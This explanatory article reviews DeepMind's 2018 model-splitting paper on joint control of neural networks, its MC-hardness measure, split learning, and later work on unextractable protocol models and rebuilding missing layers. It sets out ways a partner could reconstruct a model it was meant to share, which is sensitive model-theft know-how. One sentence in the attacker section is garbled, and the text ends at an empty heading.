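# Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting (DeepMind, 2018) and joint control of AI models

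## How a model is split, and how the protection is measured

Model splitting is a proposed way for two or more parties to control one neural network together. Each party holds a separate part of the network's parameters (the numbers learned in training that determine what the network does), so nobody can run the network alone. Miljan Martic, Jan Leike, Andrew Trask, Matteo Hessel, Shane Legg and Pushmeet Kohli proposed the idea in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, a December 2018 paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

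The paper is mostly about what happens when cooperation fails and one party uses its own part of the network to retrain the part it lacks. In some of the experiments, this took about 40% as much training as the original model, and the amount depends heavily on which part is missing. Martic and colleagues conclude that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.

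People may want joint control of a model for ordinary reasons. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Trask co-wrote, mentions partners who pool data, computing power or researchers and want to be sure of their share of the profits. A company and the public may also want different things from a model, and a firm might share control with an outside body to prove that it is complying with a law. The obstacle is what Bluemke and colleagues call the copy problem, which is that whoever receives a piece of information controls what happens to it next. A trained network is a file of parameters. A partner with the whole file can run it anywhere, even if the contract forbids it, but when the model is split, no partner ever has the whole file.

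### Consent to every pass

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters (also called weights) and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example for a single neuron, the smallest unit of a layer. The inputs are 2, −1 and 3, and the weights are −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. Their weighted sum is −2.0, which a fixed function turns into the neuron's output, 0.12. A forward pass is this calculation carried through all the layers, from the input to the network's answer.

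During training, the system also compares the network's answer with the correct one, and the size of the mistake is the loss. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. These quantities are called gradients, and the system uses them to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss. To calculate its own gradients, a layer needs only the gradients from the layer after it, not that layer's parameters, so two parties can train one network without showing each other their parameters.

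Martic and colleagues define shared governance as an arrangement in which the parties train a model jointly and each must consent to every forward pass and every backward pass. Consent to forward passes covers using the model, and consent to backward passes covers changing it. In their two-party example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. One step of training goes as follows.

1. Alice runs the training data through the first layer.
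2. She passes her layer's activations on to Bob.
3. He carries them through his own layers to the network's answer, measures the loss against the correct answers, and runs the backward pass as far as the edge of Alice's layer.
4. He sends her the gradients at that edge.
5. Alice finishes the backward pass and updates her layer.

Alice and Bob exchange no parameters. Each consents by taking part. If Alice declines step 1, Bob has no input for his layers, and if Bob declines step 3, Alice has only activations and not the model's output. When they only want to use the finished model, they stop after Bob completes the forward pass.

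A network can also be split so that each party holds part of every layer. The parties would then have to exchange numbers at each layer, instead of once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. The extra communication matters because Martic and colleagues wanted a method with less overhead than homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, cryptographic methods they considered impractical for training large networks because of their overhead.

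### Split learning uses the same exchange to protect data

Two months earlier, Gupta and Raskar (2018) had described an almost identical exchange, also between an Alice and a Bob, in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*. They also gave a short proof that splitting the training does not change the result. Running the first layers and then the remaining layers is the same calculation as running them all at once, and by the chain rule the same holds for the backward pass. Split training therefore produces the same network as training on one machine, with no loss of accuracy, if the starting parameters and the order of the data are the same.

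But Gupta and Raskar wanted to protect data. Their Alice is something like a hospital that may not hand over its records, and their Bob owns a supercomputer. The method became known as split learning, or SplitNN. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) developed it for medical use in *Split learning for health*, which appeared in the same month as the DeepMind paper. In their basic version, a radiology center trains the network up to a "cut layer" and sends that layer's activations to a server, which never receives the images. The server does need the labels, which may include a patient's diagnosis, so they also describe a U-shaped version in which the center also holds the last layers and keeps the labels.

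This work gives some idea of how much computation and communication a split model requires. Vepakomma and colleagues compare split learning with federated learning, in which every participant trains a full copy of the network on its own data and shares the updates. With 100 participants training an image classifier, each needed 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning, because the server does most of the computation in split learning. In a second comparison, which method needed less communication depended on the number of participants. With 100 participants, split learning used 6 gigabytes per participant and federated learning used 3. With 500, split learning used 1.2 and federated learning used 2.4. These networks are small by current standards, but the load is an ordinary one that engineers know how to reduce.

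Splitting a network for privacy sometimes divides control over it a little. For example, one of Gupta and Raskar's requirements is that Bob keeps some of the parameters needed to run the model. But people who use split learning often don't mind if one party ends up with the whole model. In *Split Neural Networks on PySyft and PyTorch*, a tutorial from OpenMined, the open-source privacy group with which Trask is affiliated, the hosts send their segments back to the researcher at the end, and the researcher combines them and keeps the trained model. When there are several Alices, each sends a copy of her segment to the next. Each copy is another chance for the segment to leak, which matters only if the segment itself must stay secret, not just the data.

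The choice of where to cut also differs. *Optimization of Model Splitting, Placement, and Chaining for Multi-hop Split Learning* (2026) divides a network among a chain of hosts, and chooses how many parts to make and where to cut to minimize computation and communication. Someone who wanted joint control would choose the cut that makes the missing part hardest to replace, and there is no reason to expect the two choices to match.

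Gupta and Raskar argue that Bob cannot work out Alice's parameters. If her part contains a fully connected layer (one in which every neuron receives every input) with N neurons, there are N! ways to order those neurons without changing the network's behavior, and Bob would have to search through them. With 4,096 neurons and one second per attempt, this would take longer than the age of the universe. The argument may reassure Alice if Bob has never seen her data, but it is not much use for governance, because a partner who wants a working network doesn't need her exact parameters. He would train a replacement for her part instead. Training finds workable parameters without trying every ordering, and how long it takes has to be measured.

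### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

Martic and colleagues assume the attacker has access to everything except the missing parameters. It has its own trained part of the network and either the full training data or, for a system that learns by acting in a game or other environment, the simulator of that environment.

This seems to me-style generosity is the right way round for anyone deciding whether to trust a split.

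The measurements assume that an attacker has the training data and the model's design, which is the safer assumption for anyone deciding whether to trust a split. Partners in a joint project will often have shared both anyway. If one of them has not seen the data, as in the hospital case, an attack will be harder than the measurements suggest.

The attacker's task, called model completion, is to recover a trained model's original performance given the data or simulator and some of the model's parameters. The attacker succeeds if the completed network works as well as the original, even if the parameters in the missing layer are quite different.

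Each party to a split faces its own version of this problem. Bob lacks one layer and Alice lacks all the others, so completing the model is not equally hard for both, and the split is only as secure as the easier attack allows. The protection also has an upper limit, because no split can stop an attacker with all the data and enough computing power from training a new network from scratch.

### MC-hardness

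To measure the cost of completion, one first has to say how much performance the attacker must recover. Write L(θ) for the loss of a network with parameters θ, L(θ₀) for its loss before any training, and ℓ* for the lowest loss that the original training reached. The recovery level α is the share of that improvement which the attacker must regain, and the loss it has to reach is

ℓ*_α = αℓ* + (1 − α)L(θ₀).

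At α = 1 the attacker has to match the original model, and at α = 0.5 it has to get halfway there from an untrained network.

MC-hardness compares two costs of reaching that threshold, the attacker's and the original trainer's:

MC-hardness(α) = the minimum, over the available retraining procedures, of E[cost of retraining to ℓ*_α ÷ cost of original training to ℓ*_α].

E is the average over the randomness in training, such as the random numbers a network starts from. The formula takes the minimum because a sensible attacker uses whichever available method takes the least work. The result lies between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 1 because the attacker can always train from scratch, and a value near 0 means the attacker's part is nearly as good as the whole model.

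Martic and colleagues try four retraining procedures. In T1, the attacker fills the gap with new parameters and trains the entire network. In T2, the attacker trains only the replacement and keeps the other layers fixed. This protects those layers from being disrupted while the replacement still produces noise, but it also stops them from adapting. In T3, the attacker makes the replacement larger than the missing part, because extra parameters can make training easier and the attacker doesn't have to follow the original design. In T4, the attacker changes how the starting values of the new parameters are chosen.

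For example, if training lowers a hypothetical image classifier's error from 100% to 40%, the threshold is 70% at α = 0.5 and 52% at α = 0.8.

| Recovery level α | Error to reach | Original training, steps | Retraining, steps | MC-hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 40% | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.4 |

Hardness can fall as α rises because it is the ratio of retraining steps to original training steps, and both columns go up. Between 70% and 52%, the original trainer needed another 15,000 steps and the attacker only another 1,500, so hardness fell. Over the last stretch, the attacker's progress slowed and hardness rose again. Martic and colleagues found a real case of hardness falling when they retrained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with T1. It fell from about 0.5 at α = 0.9 to about 0.4 at α = 1.

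The denominator can also mislead in another way. In the invented example, an attacker who accepts an error of 52% needs 4,000 steps, which gives a hardness of 0.2 but is only 4% of the owners' 100,000 training steps. Whether the owners should worry depends on how useful a somewhat worse copy would be.

A hardness of 0.4 at α = 1 means that the attacker must spend 40% of the original training cost, so holding part of the model saves it 60%. Whether this deters an attacker depends on how much the original training cost. An attacker could probably find $4,000 if the original training cost $10,000, but many partners could not raise $40 million if it cost $100 million. This is why the paper's conclusion is limited to cases where training is very expensive.

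### Four procedures give only an upper bound

Hardness is defined as a minimum over all the procedures available to an attacker, and Martic and colleagues tried four. If the lowest value among the four is 0.4, hardness is at most 0.4, but a fifth procedure might give 0.1. Martic and colleagues acknowledge that their reported figures are therefore upper bounds.

An upper bound can show that a split is bad, but not that it is good. A party that relies on the split needs a lower bound, which gives some assurance that nobody can rebuild the model with less than a given amount of resources.

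Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, face the same difficulty. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) uses the lowest cost at which an attacker can fool a given model, a measure that closely resembles MC-hardness. Either that minimum or a tight lower bound on it can measure security, though upper bounds are easier to find. That field has some proofs of lower bounds, but according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), they tend to hold only for a particular network and set of examples. Martic and colleagues have no such proof for model completion.

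The definition has to limit what an attacker may do, because a procedure that simply wrote in the correct missing parameters would need no training and would give every split a hardness of 0. A footnote in the paper rules out such unrealistic procedures, but which procedures count as realistic is a matter of judgment, and at least one plausible attack falls outside the paper's four procedures, T1 to T4. Bob receives Alice's activations at every step and could save them. Under the paper's assumptions he also has the training data, so he would know both the inputs and the outputs of Alice's layer and could train a substitute to reproduce her outputs directly. Activations from early in training would be of little help, since her layer was still changing, but those from the finished model would match it exactly. None of the four procedures uses these saved activations. If using them reduces the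 training required, the split's true hardness is lower than the four procedures can show.

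## What the 2018 experiments found

In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic and colleagues played both the owner and the attacker. They trained a network, overwrote one part of it (usually a single layer) with random values, and retrained the network until it performed as well as before.

The attacker in these experiments always holds most of the network's layers. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob is trying to replace Alice's single layer. Martic and colleagues did not measure Alice's attack on Bob's layers, which would presumably take nearly as much computation as training from scratch. They also did not test a split in which each party holds part of every layer. They expected such a model to be easy to complete, because dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, can teach networks to cope with missing pieces.

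### The five models

Two of the models, AlexNet and ResNet50, are image classifiers trained by supervised learning. The network predicts a label for each photograph, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the prediction closer to the correct label. The photographs came from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. AlexNet has eight layers, each of which passes its output only to the next. ResNet50 is a residual network, with skip connections that carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the block's output.

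The other three models used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in a game and learns from the rewards it receives rather than from correct answers supplied to it. The agent produces its own training data by playing, so one that plays badly seldom sees the later parts of a game. A3C and Rainbow used a separate network for each Atari game, and their results are averages over 44 and 54 games, respectively. IMPALA was a single agent trained on 28 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, for a billion steps in total.

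Martic and colleagues left out games and levels in which the original agent had learned little, because there was hardly any performance to recover. This removed 13 Atari games for A3C, three for Rainbow, and two of IMPALA's 28 levels. They ran each experiment three times for the classifiers and Rainbow, five times for IMPALA, and ten times for A3C, with different random numbers each time.

### The cost of full recovery

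The table gives mean hardness at α = 1, where the attacker must match the original model. The attacker retrains the whole network under T1 and only the replacement under T2. Hardness is a minimum, so the lower of the two figures applies. All five networks begin with convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image.

| Model | Part reset | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First convolutional layer | 0.59 | 1.00 |
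| AlexNet | Each of six later layers | 0.39–0.42 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | Each part tested | 0.34–0.37 | 1.00 |
| A3C | First convolutional layer | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| A3C | Second convolutional layer | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| A3C | Third convolutional layer | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| A3C | Fully connected layer | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| A3C | Policy head (chooses actions) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| A3C | Value head (predicts rewards) | 0.11 | 0.26 |
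| Rainbow, old experience erased | Each of three convolutional layers | 0.70–0.71 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Rainbow, old experience kept | Each of three convolutional layers | 0.38–0.51 | 0.59–0.89 |
| IMPALA | Each of five layers | 0.39–0.52 | 0.48–0.71 |

A figure of 1.00 apparently means that retraining never reached the original performance, so the attacker gained nothing over training from scratch. One such failure raised AlexNet's figure to 0.59, which is the mean of three runs for one layer (0.38, 0.39 and 1.00). The median of 0.39 is a better guide and matches the other layers.

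Martic and colleagues estimated that full recovery takes about 40% of the original training in many settings. (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, later estimated that recovering a split language model takes at least 60% of the text needed to train from scratch.) Martic and colleagues tried T3 and T4 only on A3C, and neither reduced the training needed: larger replacement layers did worse than the original design, and different starting values made no significant difference. For the other four models, the upper bound on hardness is based on T1 and T2 alone.

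T2 never fully restored either classifier. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found a milder version of this problem. They froze the lower layers of a similar eight-layer network, reset the layers above, and retrained those on the same images. The network fell short of its original performance when they made the cut in the middle, but recovered when they let all the layers learn. They concluded that neighboring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone. A replacement under T2 usually has to fit frozen layers on both sides, which is probably harder. But T2 also failed on AlexNet layers near the top, where Yosinski and colleagues saw little trouble, so adaptation between layers is unlikely to be the full explanation.

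### A slightly worse classifier is cheap

An attacker's task was much easier if they would accept a somewhat worse classifier. At α = 0.8, hardness was below 0.1 for every part of ResNet50 that Martic and colleagues reset, and between 0.08 and 0.23 for AlexNet. At α = 0.9, hardness for ResNet50 was still at most 0.15 with the better method for each part. One block near the top of the network had a hardness of 0.40 under T1 but 0.15 under T2. The high T1 result recurred every time, and they could not explain it.

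(The ResNet50 tables for α below 1 appear to contain a labeling mistake. Rows marked S1 B2, S1 B3 and S1 B4 would be later blocks of the network's first section, but the description of the experiment and the table for α = 1 both indicate the first blocks of sections 2, 3 and 4.)

Aiming for partial recovery usually reduced hardness less for the agents, and the reduction varied among them. The hardness of A3C's fully connected layer fell from 0.34 at α = 1 to 0.21 at α = 0.8 and 0.13 at α = 0.5. With the better method at each α, the hardness of its first layer fell from 0.68 to 0.60 and then 0.45. When the old experience was kept, the hardness of Rainbow's second convolutional layer fell from 0.38 to 0.26 at α = 0.8 and was no lower at α = 0.5. IMPALA was the only agent that showed almost no reduction. Regaining half of its improvement took between 30% and 59% of the steps that the original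 agent had needed to get that far, about the same proportion as for full recovery.

### Location matters more than size

In A3C, layers with fewer parameters tended to be harder to replace, which suggests that the network did not store what it had learned evenly across its parameters. The first layer has 8,192 of the network's 1,267,200 parameters, less than 1%, and its hardness was 0.94 under T1 and 0.68 under T2. The fully connected layer has 93% of the parameters, and its hardness was 0.34 under T1. In IMPALA, a layer with 432 parameters was almost as hard to replace as one with 3.5 million.

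Martic and colleagues also built a small AlexNet with 7.5 million parameters and a large one with 54.7 million, and found no significant difference in hardness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they scaled all the layers together and so hardly changed the missing share of parameters. The largest layer has 56% of the parameters in the small network and 69% in the large one. A comparison within the standard AlexNet is more informative. Its second fully connected layer has 480 times as many parameters as its first convolutional layer, yet the hardness in a typical run was about 40% for both.

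"Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting" offers a conjecture to explain the A3C results. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a new first layer gives all the others unfamiliar input. This may make the gradients in the upper layers wrong, which would slow training. Freezing the upper layers should then help when a low layer is missing, and the tables are consistent with this, since T2 beats T1 on A3C's first two layers. But in the paper's text the result is reversed, with T2 doing better from the third convolutional layer upward. Either that sentence or the table headings must be wrong. In both cases the two figures for A3C's first layer are 0.68 and 0.94, and the lower one is the best estimate.

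Rainbow's results also don't fit the conjecture well. Its three convolutional layers are the same size as A3C's, and it played many of the same games, but all three layers had a hardness of about 0.7 when its old experience was erased. AlexNet's hardness at full recovery also shows no clear trend from the bottom layers to the top. Martic and colleagues list the difference as an open question.

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* suggests that skip connections in ResNet50 spread what the network has learned across many layers, so the location of the missing part matters less. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) found some support for this in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They reset single layers of trained networks and measured the damage without retraining. The lowest layers were critical in networks without skip connections, while in residual networks the critical layers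 were spread out. Each section of a residual network resembled a plain network, with the more sensitive layers at the start.

Martic and colleagues made most of their ResNet50 resets at the start of each section, so the blocks they did not test may be even easier to replace. When Zhang and colleagues returned one of these other blocks in an ImageNet ResNet50 to the values it had before training, the error rate rose from 34.7% to 38.5% on average. This corresponds to an α of about 0.94 without retraining. In a small fully connected network, the upper layers also worked with their original starting values, but not with new random ones. Joint owners would therefore have to keep the starting values secret as well as the trained ones.

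Language models may follow yet another pattern. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) covers a 30-layer model with 135 million parameters. Removing the first layer had no effect, while removing the second raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2,737%. Several middle layers were also critical. A critical layer might still be quick to relearn, but results like these give little reason to expect one rule about where to split a model to hold for every kind of network.

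Martic and colleagues suggest that because a computer can measure hardness automatically, it could also search for network designs that are hard to complete.

### Old experience makes an agent easier to rebuild

An agent with a missing layer plays badly, so it has to explore its environment again before it can collect useful experience. Martic and colleagues conjecture that this is why their reinforcement learning models were harder to complete. They also conjecture that a damaged agent may explore worse than an untrained one.

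The researchers used Rainbow to test how keeping the trained agent's past experience affects hardness. Rainbow learns from examples drawn from a replay buffer, which stores its last million moves, each with what the agent saw before and after the move and the reward it received. In one set of runs, the researchers emptied the buffer before retraining, and in another they left it full of the trained agent's play. Under T1, keeping the old experience cut the hardness of the first convolutional layer from 0.71 to 0.51, the second from 0.70 to 0.38, and the third from 0.71 to 0.40.

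Later work on improving agents supports the same conclusion. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents often learn too much from their earliest experience, and that periodically resetting some or all of the network helps if the replay buffer is kept. In one simulated running task, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps, and each time the agent returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps. Periodically emptying the buffer seriously harmed performance. *AltNet* (2025) criticizes full resets because they cause sharp drops in performance. Those drops matter to anyone who needs the agent to keep working, but an attacker can wait for it to recover.

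Joint control therefore also requires protecting recordings of a trained agent's play. In the running task, the agent regained its performance using its recordings, even though none of its parameters were kept. A partner who ran the game during training could easily have kept such recordings, so the lower Rainbow figures apply to that partner.

### Reinforcement learning was not harder throughout

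Martic and colleagues' tables contradict their statement that, at α = 1, the supervised models were easier to complete than the reinforcement learning agents in all their experiments. Under T1, A3C's fully connected layer and policy head had hardness scores of 0.34 and 0.29, which made them no harder to complete than the parts of ResNet50 and easier than those of AlexNet. IMPALA's memory layer scored 0.39, about the same as AlexNet.

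The value head of A3C was the easiest part of any model to replace, at 0.11, and even that figure overstates the protection the head gives. A3C uses it only while learning, so someone who just wants to run the finished agent doesn't need it. The claim does hold for the hardest cases, A3C's first layer and Rainbow with an empty buffer.

### The learning rate may account for much of the 40%

The comparison between the two kinds of learning has a more serious problem, which also affects the 40% figure. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers often start with a high rate and cut it in stages, and the error tends to drop soon after a cut. Martic and colleagues made these cuts earlier when retraining the classifiers than in the original training, because this worked better, but they kept the original settings for the agents. The attacker on a classifier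 therefore had both most of the trained parameters and a faster training schedule, while the attacker on an agent had only the parameters.

The AlexNet results look very much like a product of this schedule. The original run made its first cut after 60,000 steps and the retraining run after 30,000. At α = 0.9, hardness under T1 was exactly 0.5 for all seven layers, with no variation between runs. This would be expected if each run crossed the threshold just after its first cut, whichever layer was missing.

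The figures for full recovery also fit this explanation. AlexNet's original training lasted 120,000 steps, and the second cut in retraining came at step 45,000. If the original network peaked near the end of training and the retrained one caught up just after the second cut, hardness would be slightly above 45,000 ÷ 120,000, or 0.375. The successful runs had a hardness between 0.38 and 0.45. For ResNet50, the cut in retraining came at step 20,000 and the original training lasted 60,000 steps, which gives 0.33. The hardness in those runs was between 0.34 and 0.38.

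Martic and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, and the match is not proof. But it would explain why hardness hardly varied from layer to layer in the classifiers. It would also weaken the AlexNet evidence that size is unimportant, since the schedule could have hidden a real difference. The A3C evidence on size would not be affected, because A3C's schedule did not change.

This could bias the 40% in either direction. An attacker who cut the learning rate even earlier might have finished sooner, so the true hardness could be lower. But the owners could perhaps also have shortened their training with a faster schedule, and the kept parameters would then save an attacker less than 60% of that training.

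*Budgeted Training* (Li, Yumer and Ramanan, 2019) gives an idea of how much a faster schedule can achieve without any kept parameters. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, was trained on ImageNet from scratch and reached 69.34% accuracy on the full schedule. With the same schedule compressed to half the steps, it reached 67.96%, or about 98% of the improvement. But the full schedule went through the images 100 times, compared with only about 24 for AlexNet, so AlexNet's schedule probably had fewer steps to spare.

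Martic and colleagues do not report training AlexNet and ResNet50 from scratch on the retraining schedule. Without that comparison, their results do not show how much of the saving came from the parameters the attacker kept and how much came from the schedule.

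## Whether split models can be rebuilt: later evidence

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* ends by listing several untested possibilities. An attacker might find a faster way to retrain, might have kept activations from earlier use of the model, or might add its own examples to the training data. The owners might also design a network to be hard to complete. Later researchers have answered some of these questions, mostly while studying other problems.

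The closest later work proposes that strangers train large models together over the internet. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) suggests paying those who contribute computing power with a share in the finished model, since volunteers alone would not supply enough. The volunteer network Folding@home peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS in 2020, while the chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 came to about 350 exaFLOPS. But a share is worth little if one participant can leave with the parameters and run the model more cheaply in a single data center. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable model take more computing power than training one from scratch.

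Long's requirement means that the ratio of the compute needed for extraction to the compute needed for training must be above 1. MC-hardness never exceeds 1, so this is the strictest possible requirement, and the parts an attacker collects must save it no work. The 2018 figure of about 0.4 falls well short.

### Parts that stop fitting together

Long and colleagues presented Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs), a method aimed at this problem, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They work at Pluralis, a research lab that organizes open training runs of this kind, so they have a stake in the method's success. They do not cite the 2018 paper, and UPMs are better read as parallel work than a follow-up.

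In a UPM, each participant runs one stage, which is a block of consecutive layers. Several participants hold copies of each stage so that work continues if one leaves. Alice and Bob's split was fixed, but participants in a UPM can come and go, so an attacker could repeatedly leave, rejoin under a new name and receive a different stage until it had collected them all.

The defense is to keep changing the stages. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies by 4, for a total of 12. The holders can double the first number and halve the second, and 6 × 2 is still 12. Later they can multiply the first number by 5 and divide the second by 5, which gives 30 × 0.4, still 12. Someone who copied the first layer after the first change and the second layer after the second has 6 × 0.4, or 2.4, so the copied model doesn't work.

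In a real network the factor is a matrix. Let V be the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first weight matrix of the next. The holders choose a random invertible matrix T and make two replacements:

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U.

T and T⁻¹ cancel, so the model computes the same function as before. The holders then delete T. To join stages from different times, an attacker needs the product of all the matrices used in between. In the language model Llama 3.2 1B, that product is a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million entries, too many to find by trial. But participants see the latest matrix at their own boundary, so the system makes newcomers wait for two changes before they join.

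Long and colleagues also calculate the chance that an attacker collects a matching set anyway, which with the matrices requires getting every stage within three consecutive changes. The chance is about N(3pR)^S, where N is the number of changes the system makes, p is the share of the computers the attacker runs, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. For 20 stages, 10 copies of each, an attacker with 0.1% of the computers, and a million changes, the chance is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁵. The same attacker would almost certainly collect the whole model if the system didn't use the matrices.

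That figure depends on the network's design. Skip connections tie each stage to the matrices on both sides of it. Without skip connections, the attacker would only need each pair of neighboring stages from about the same time, and would again almost certainly succeed in this example. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, already have skip connections. So in at least one case, architecture makes a split model harder to steal, although Martic and colleagues had found residual networks easier to complete.

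The calculation also shows that the method needs far more than the honest majority Long and colleagues say they assume. They expect between 3 and 100 copies of each stage. With 100 copies and 20 stages, an attacker running 1% of the computers would have a 37% chance of collecting every stage within any three consecutive changes, if the system reassigned computers to stages at random each time. They add rules to prevent this, such as keeping each computer at the same stage, so the security of a large UPM would depend on those rules as much as on the matrices.

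The changes add little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, Long and colleagues measured about 3% more delay, 0.1% more network traffic and 10% more GPU memory use when the model answers queries. Training took 1.6% longer. Rounding errors build up with every change, but if each holder keeps a high-precision copy of its weights, 10,000 changes barely affect the model's predictions. Three sizes of the language model GPT-2 learned as well with the changes as without them.

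UPMs restrict the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new parameters. The widely used Adam keeps running averages of squared gradients, which the holders cannot convert when the matrices change, so Long and colleagues used Muon instead. They simulated everything on single machines with small models. They mention a public run in which participants trained a split model of 7.5 billion parameters over the internet, but do not present it as a test of UPMs.

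### Repairing mismatched parts

An attacker with a full set of mismatched stages could still try to repair them by further training. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B by making every boundary between layers inconsistent. The assembled model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained network. Lowering it to 20 on web text took roughly 60% of the compute needed to reach 20 from scratch, whether they started from Meta's released parameters or from a model they had trained themselves. Reaching a perplexity of 17 took about 80%. Of the several learning rates they tried for the attacker, the best was close to the usual rate for training from scratch, which suggests that the mismatched layers retained little of use.

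They express the result as an excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = compute to obtain an equivalent model ÷ compute that trained the original.

The numerator includes whatever the attacker spends on taking part in the system. The ratio closely resembles MC-hardness, but comparing 0.6 with the 2018 figure doesn't show that UPMs are 50% harder to complete, because the two attackers faced different problems. In 2018 the attacker was missing one part of the network, and the parts it held fitted together. The attacker in the Llama test had every layer, but no neighboring layers fitted each other.

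Long and colleagues measured only one kind of repair, so their figure of 0.6 is an upper bound on the ratio for the best attack, as the 2018 figures were. Their claim that the ratio does not fall below 0.6 is therefore too strong. They also did not report some easier cases. A real stage would usually contain several layers, which leaves fewer boundaries to repair. When only a few boundaries were inconsistent, the best learning rate was closer to the one for ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that more of the original model had survived. An attacker who held most of the stages from a single moment would face something close to the 2018 problem, for which Long and colleagues give no measurement.

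Whether a ratio of 0.6 is enough depends on the attacker. Long and colleagues argue that any ratio above 0.1 would probably keep a model out of reach of individual attackers and coalitions, because even 10% of a very large training bill is a lot of money. This is a much weaker standard than Long had set a year earlier. It is reasonable for a network of small contributors, but less reassuring for a project shared between companies or governments, some of which could pay 60% of the bill, let alone 10%.

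Activations are a more serious weakness. An attacker who can compare activations for the same input at two different times may be able to calculate the missing matrices directly, which would reduce the ratio almost to zero. Long and colleagues reply that the system sends data to participants at random, so identical inputs should rarely recur, and that checks for unusual activations would catch anyone who tried to repeat them. They did not test either defense. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, broke several published schemes for hiding a model's weights on users' devices, though those schemes used lighter disguises and the attacker knew which public model the owner had started from.

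For a fixed pair like Alice and Bob, UPMs add little. Bob never holds Alice's layer, so he has no old copies to match up. He still faces the problem from the 2018 paper, which is how to rebuild the layer he lacks. For language models, the best evidence on this problem comes from engineers who lose or remove layers for other reasons.

### Language models with missing layers

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, train language models on rented computers that can become unavailable at any time. When one does, the model loses a block of layers. Their method, CheckFree, replaces the lost block with a weighted average of the two neighboring blocks and continues training. This works because the layers of a transformer all have the same shape. In a model of 500 million parameters, averaging did better than copying one neighbor, and copying did much better than filling the gap with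 random values, as Martic and colleagues did.

Without failures, the model's progress leveled off after about 10,000 steps. With a 16% chance of failure per hour, it took about 22,000 steps over 563 hours to reach the same point. At that rate, there would have been at least 90 failures, each destroying a sixth of the layers. The published timings therefore suggest that the average failure added roughly 130 steps at most, a little over 1% of a run without failures.

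Completing a finished model would probably take more training, because failures early in training destroy little and the model only had to reach a set loss, not its best possible one. At the same failure rate, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters also ended up somewhat worse, with a perplexity of 17.6 on one dataset after 30,000 steps, against 16.1 without failures. Still, 1% is so far below 40% that the 2018 figure may be much too high for the middle layers of a language model. Long and colleagues did not test whether their changing matrices would stop this shortcut from working.

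The end blocks are harder to replace. Each has only one neighbor, and when Blagoev and colleagues copied that neighbor, performance dropped significantly. A partner who wants its share of a language model to be hard to replace would do better to hold an end block than a middle one. A variant called CheckFree+ reverses the order of the first two blocks, and of the last two, on half of the training data, so that the neighbors learn to do the end blocks' work. This protects a training run against failures, but it would also help an attacker replace a missing end block.

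These results all measure how well a model predicts text, but a model can recover most of that ability without recovering everything its owners value. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several language models and retrained the rest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice and similar tests, but only 63% on tasks that required writing out an answer, such as mathematics and programming.

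Even training aimed at school mathematics problems did not restore the models' original accuracy. Llama solved 79.3% of the problems when intact, 0.9% after losing the layers, and at best 51.5% after the training. Mistral solved 46.1% when intact and 11.3% after the training.

Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, a public model whose makers removed half the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and then trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens (word fragments). After some further training, it still scored only about half as high as the original in mathematics and a third as high in programming, and it could not reliably do single-digit arithmetic.

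This is only somewhat encouraging for joint owners. Shrestha and colleagues did not replace the old layers with new ones, as an attacker would, and they did most of their retraining on a single GPU. They do not claim that recovery is impossible, and Minitron's developers report better results after more training that included mathematics and code. The experiments do suggest that how hard it is to rebuild a stolen model depends on the ability the thief wants. Long and colleagues measured only perplexity, so their 60% may not be enough to produce a model that can do arithmetic.

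### Copying the model's answers

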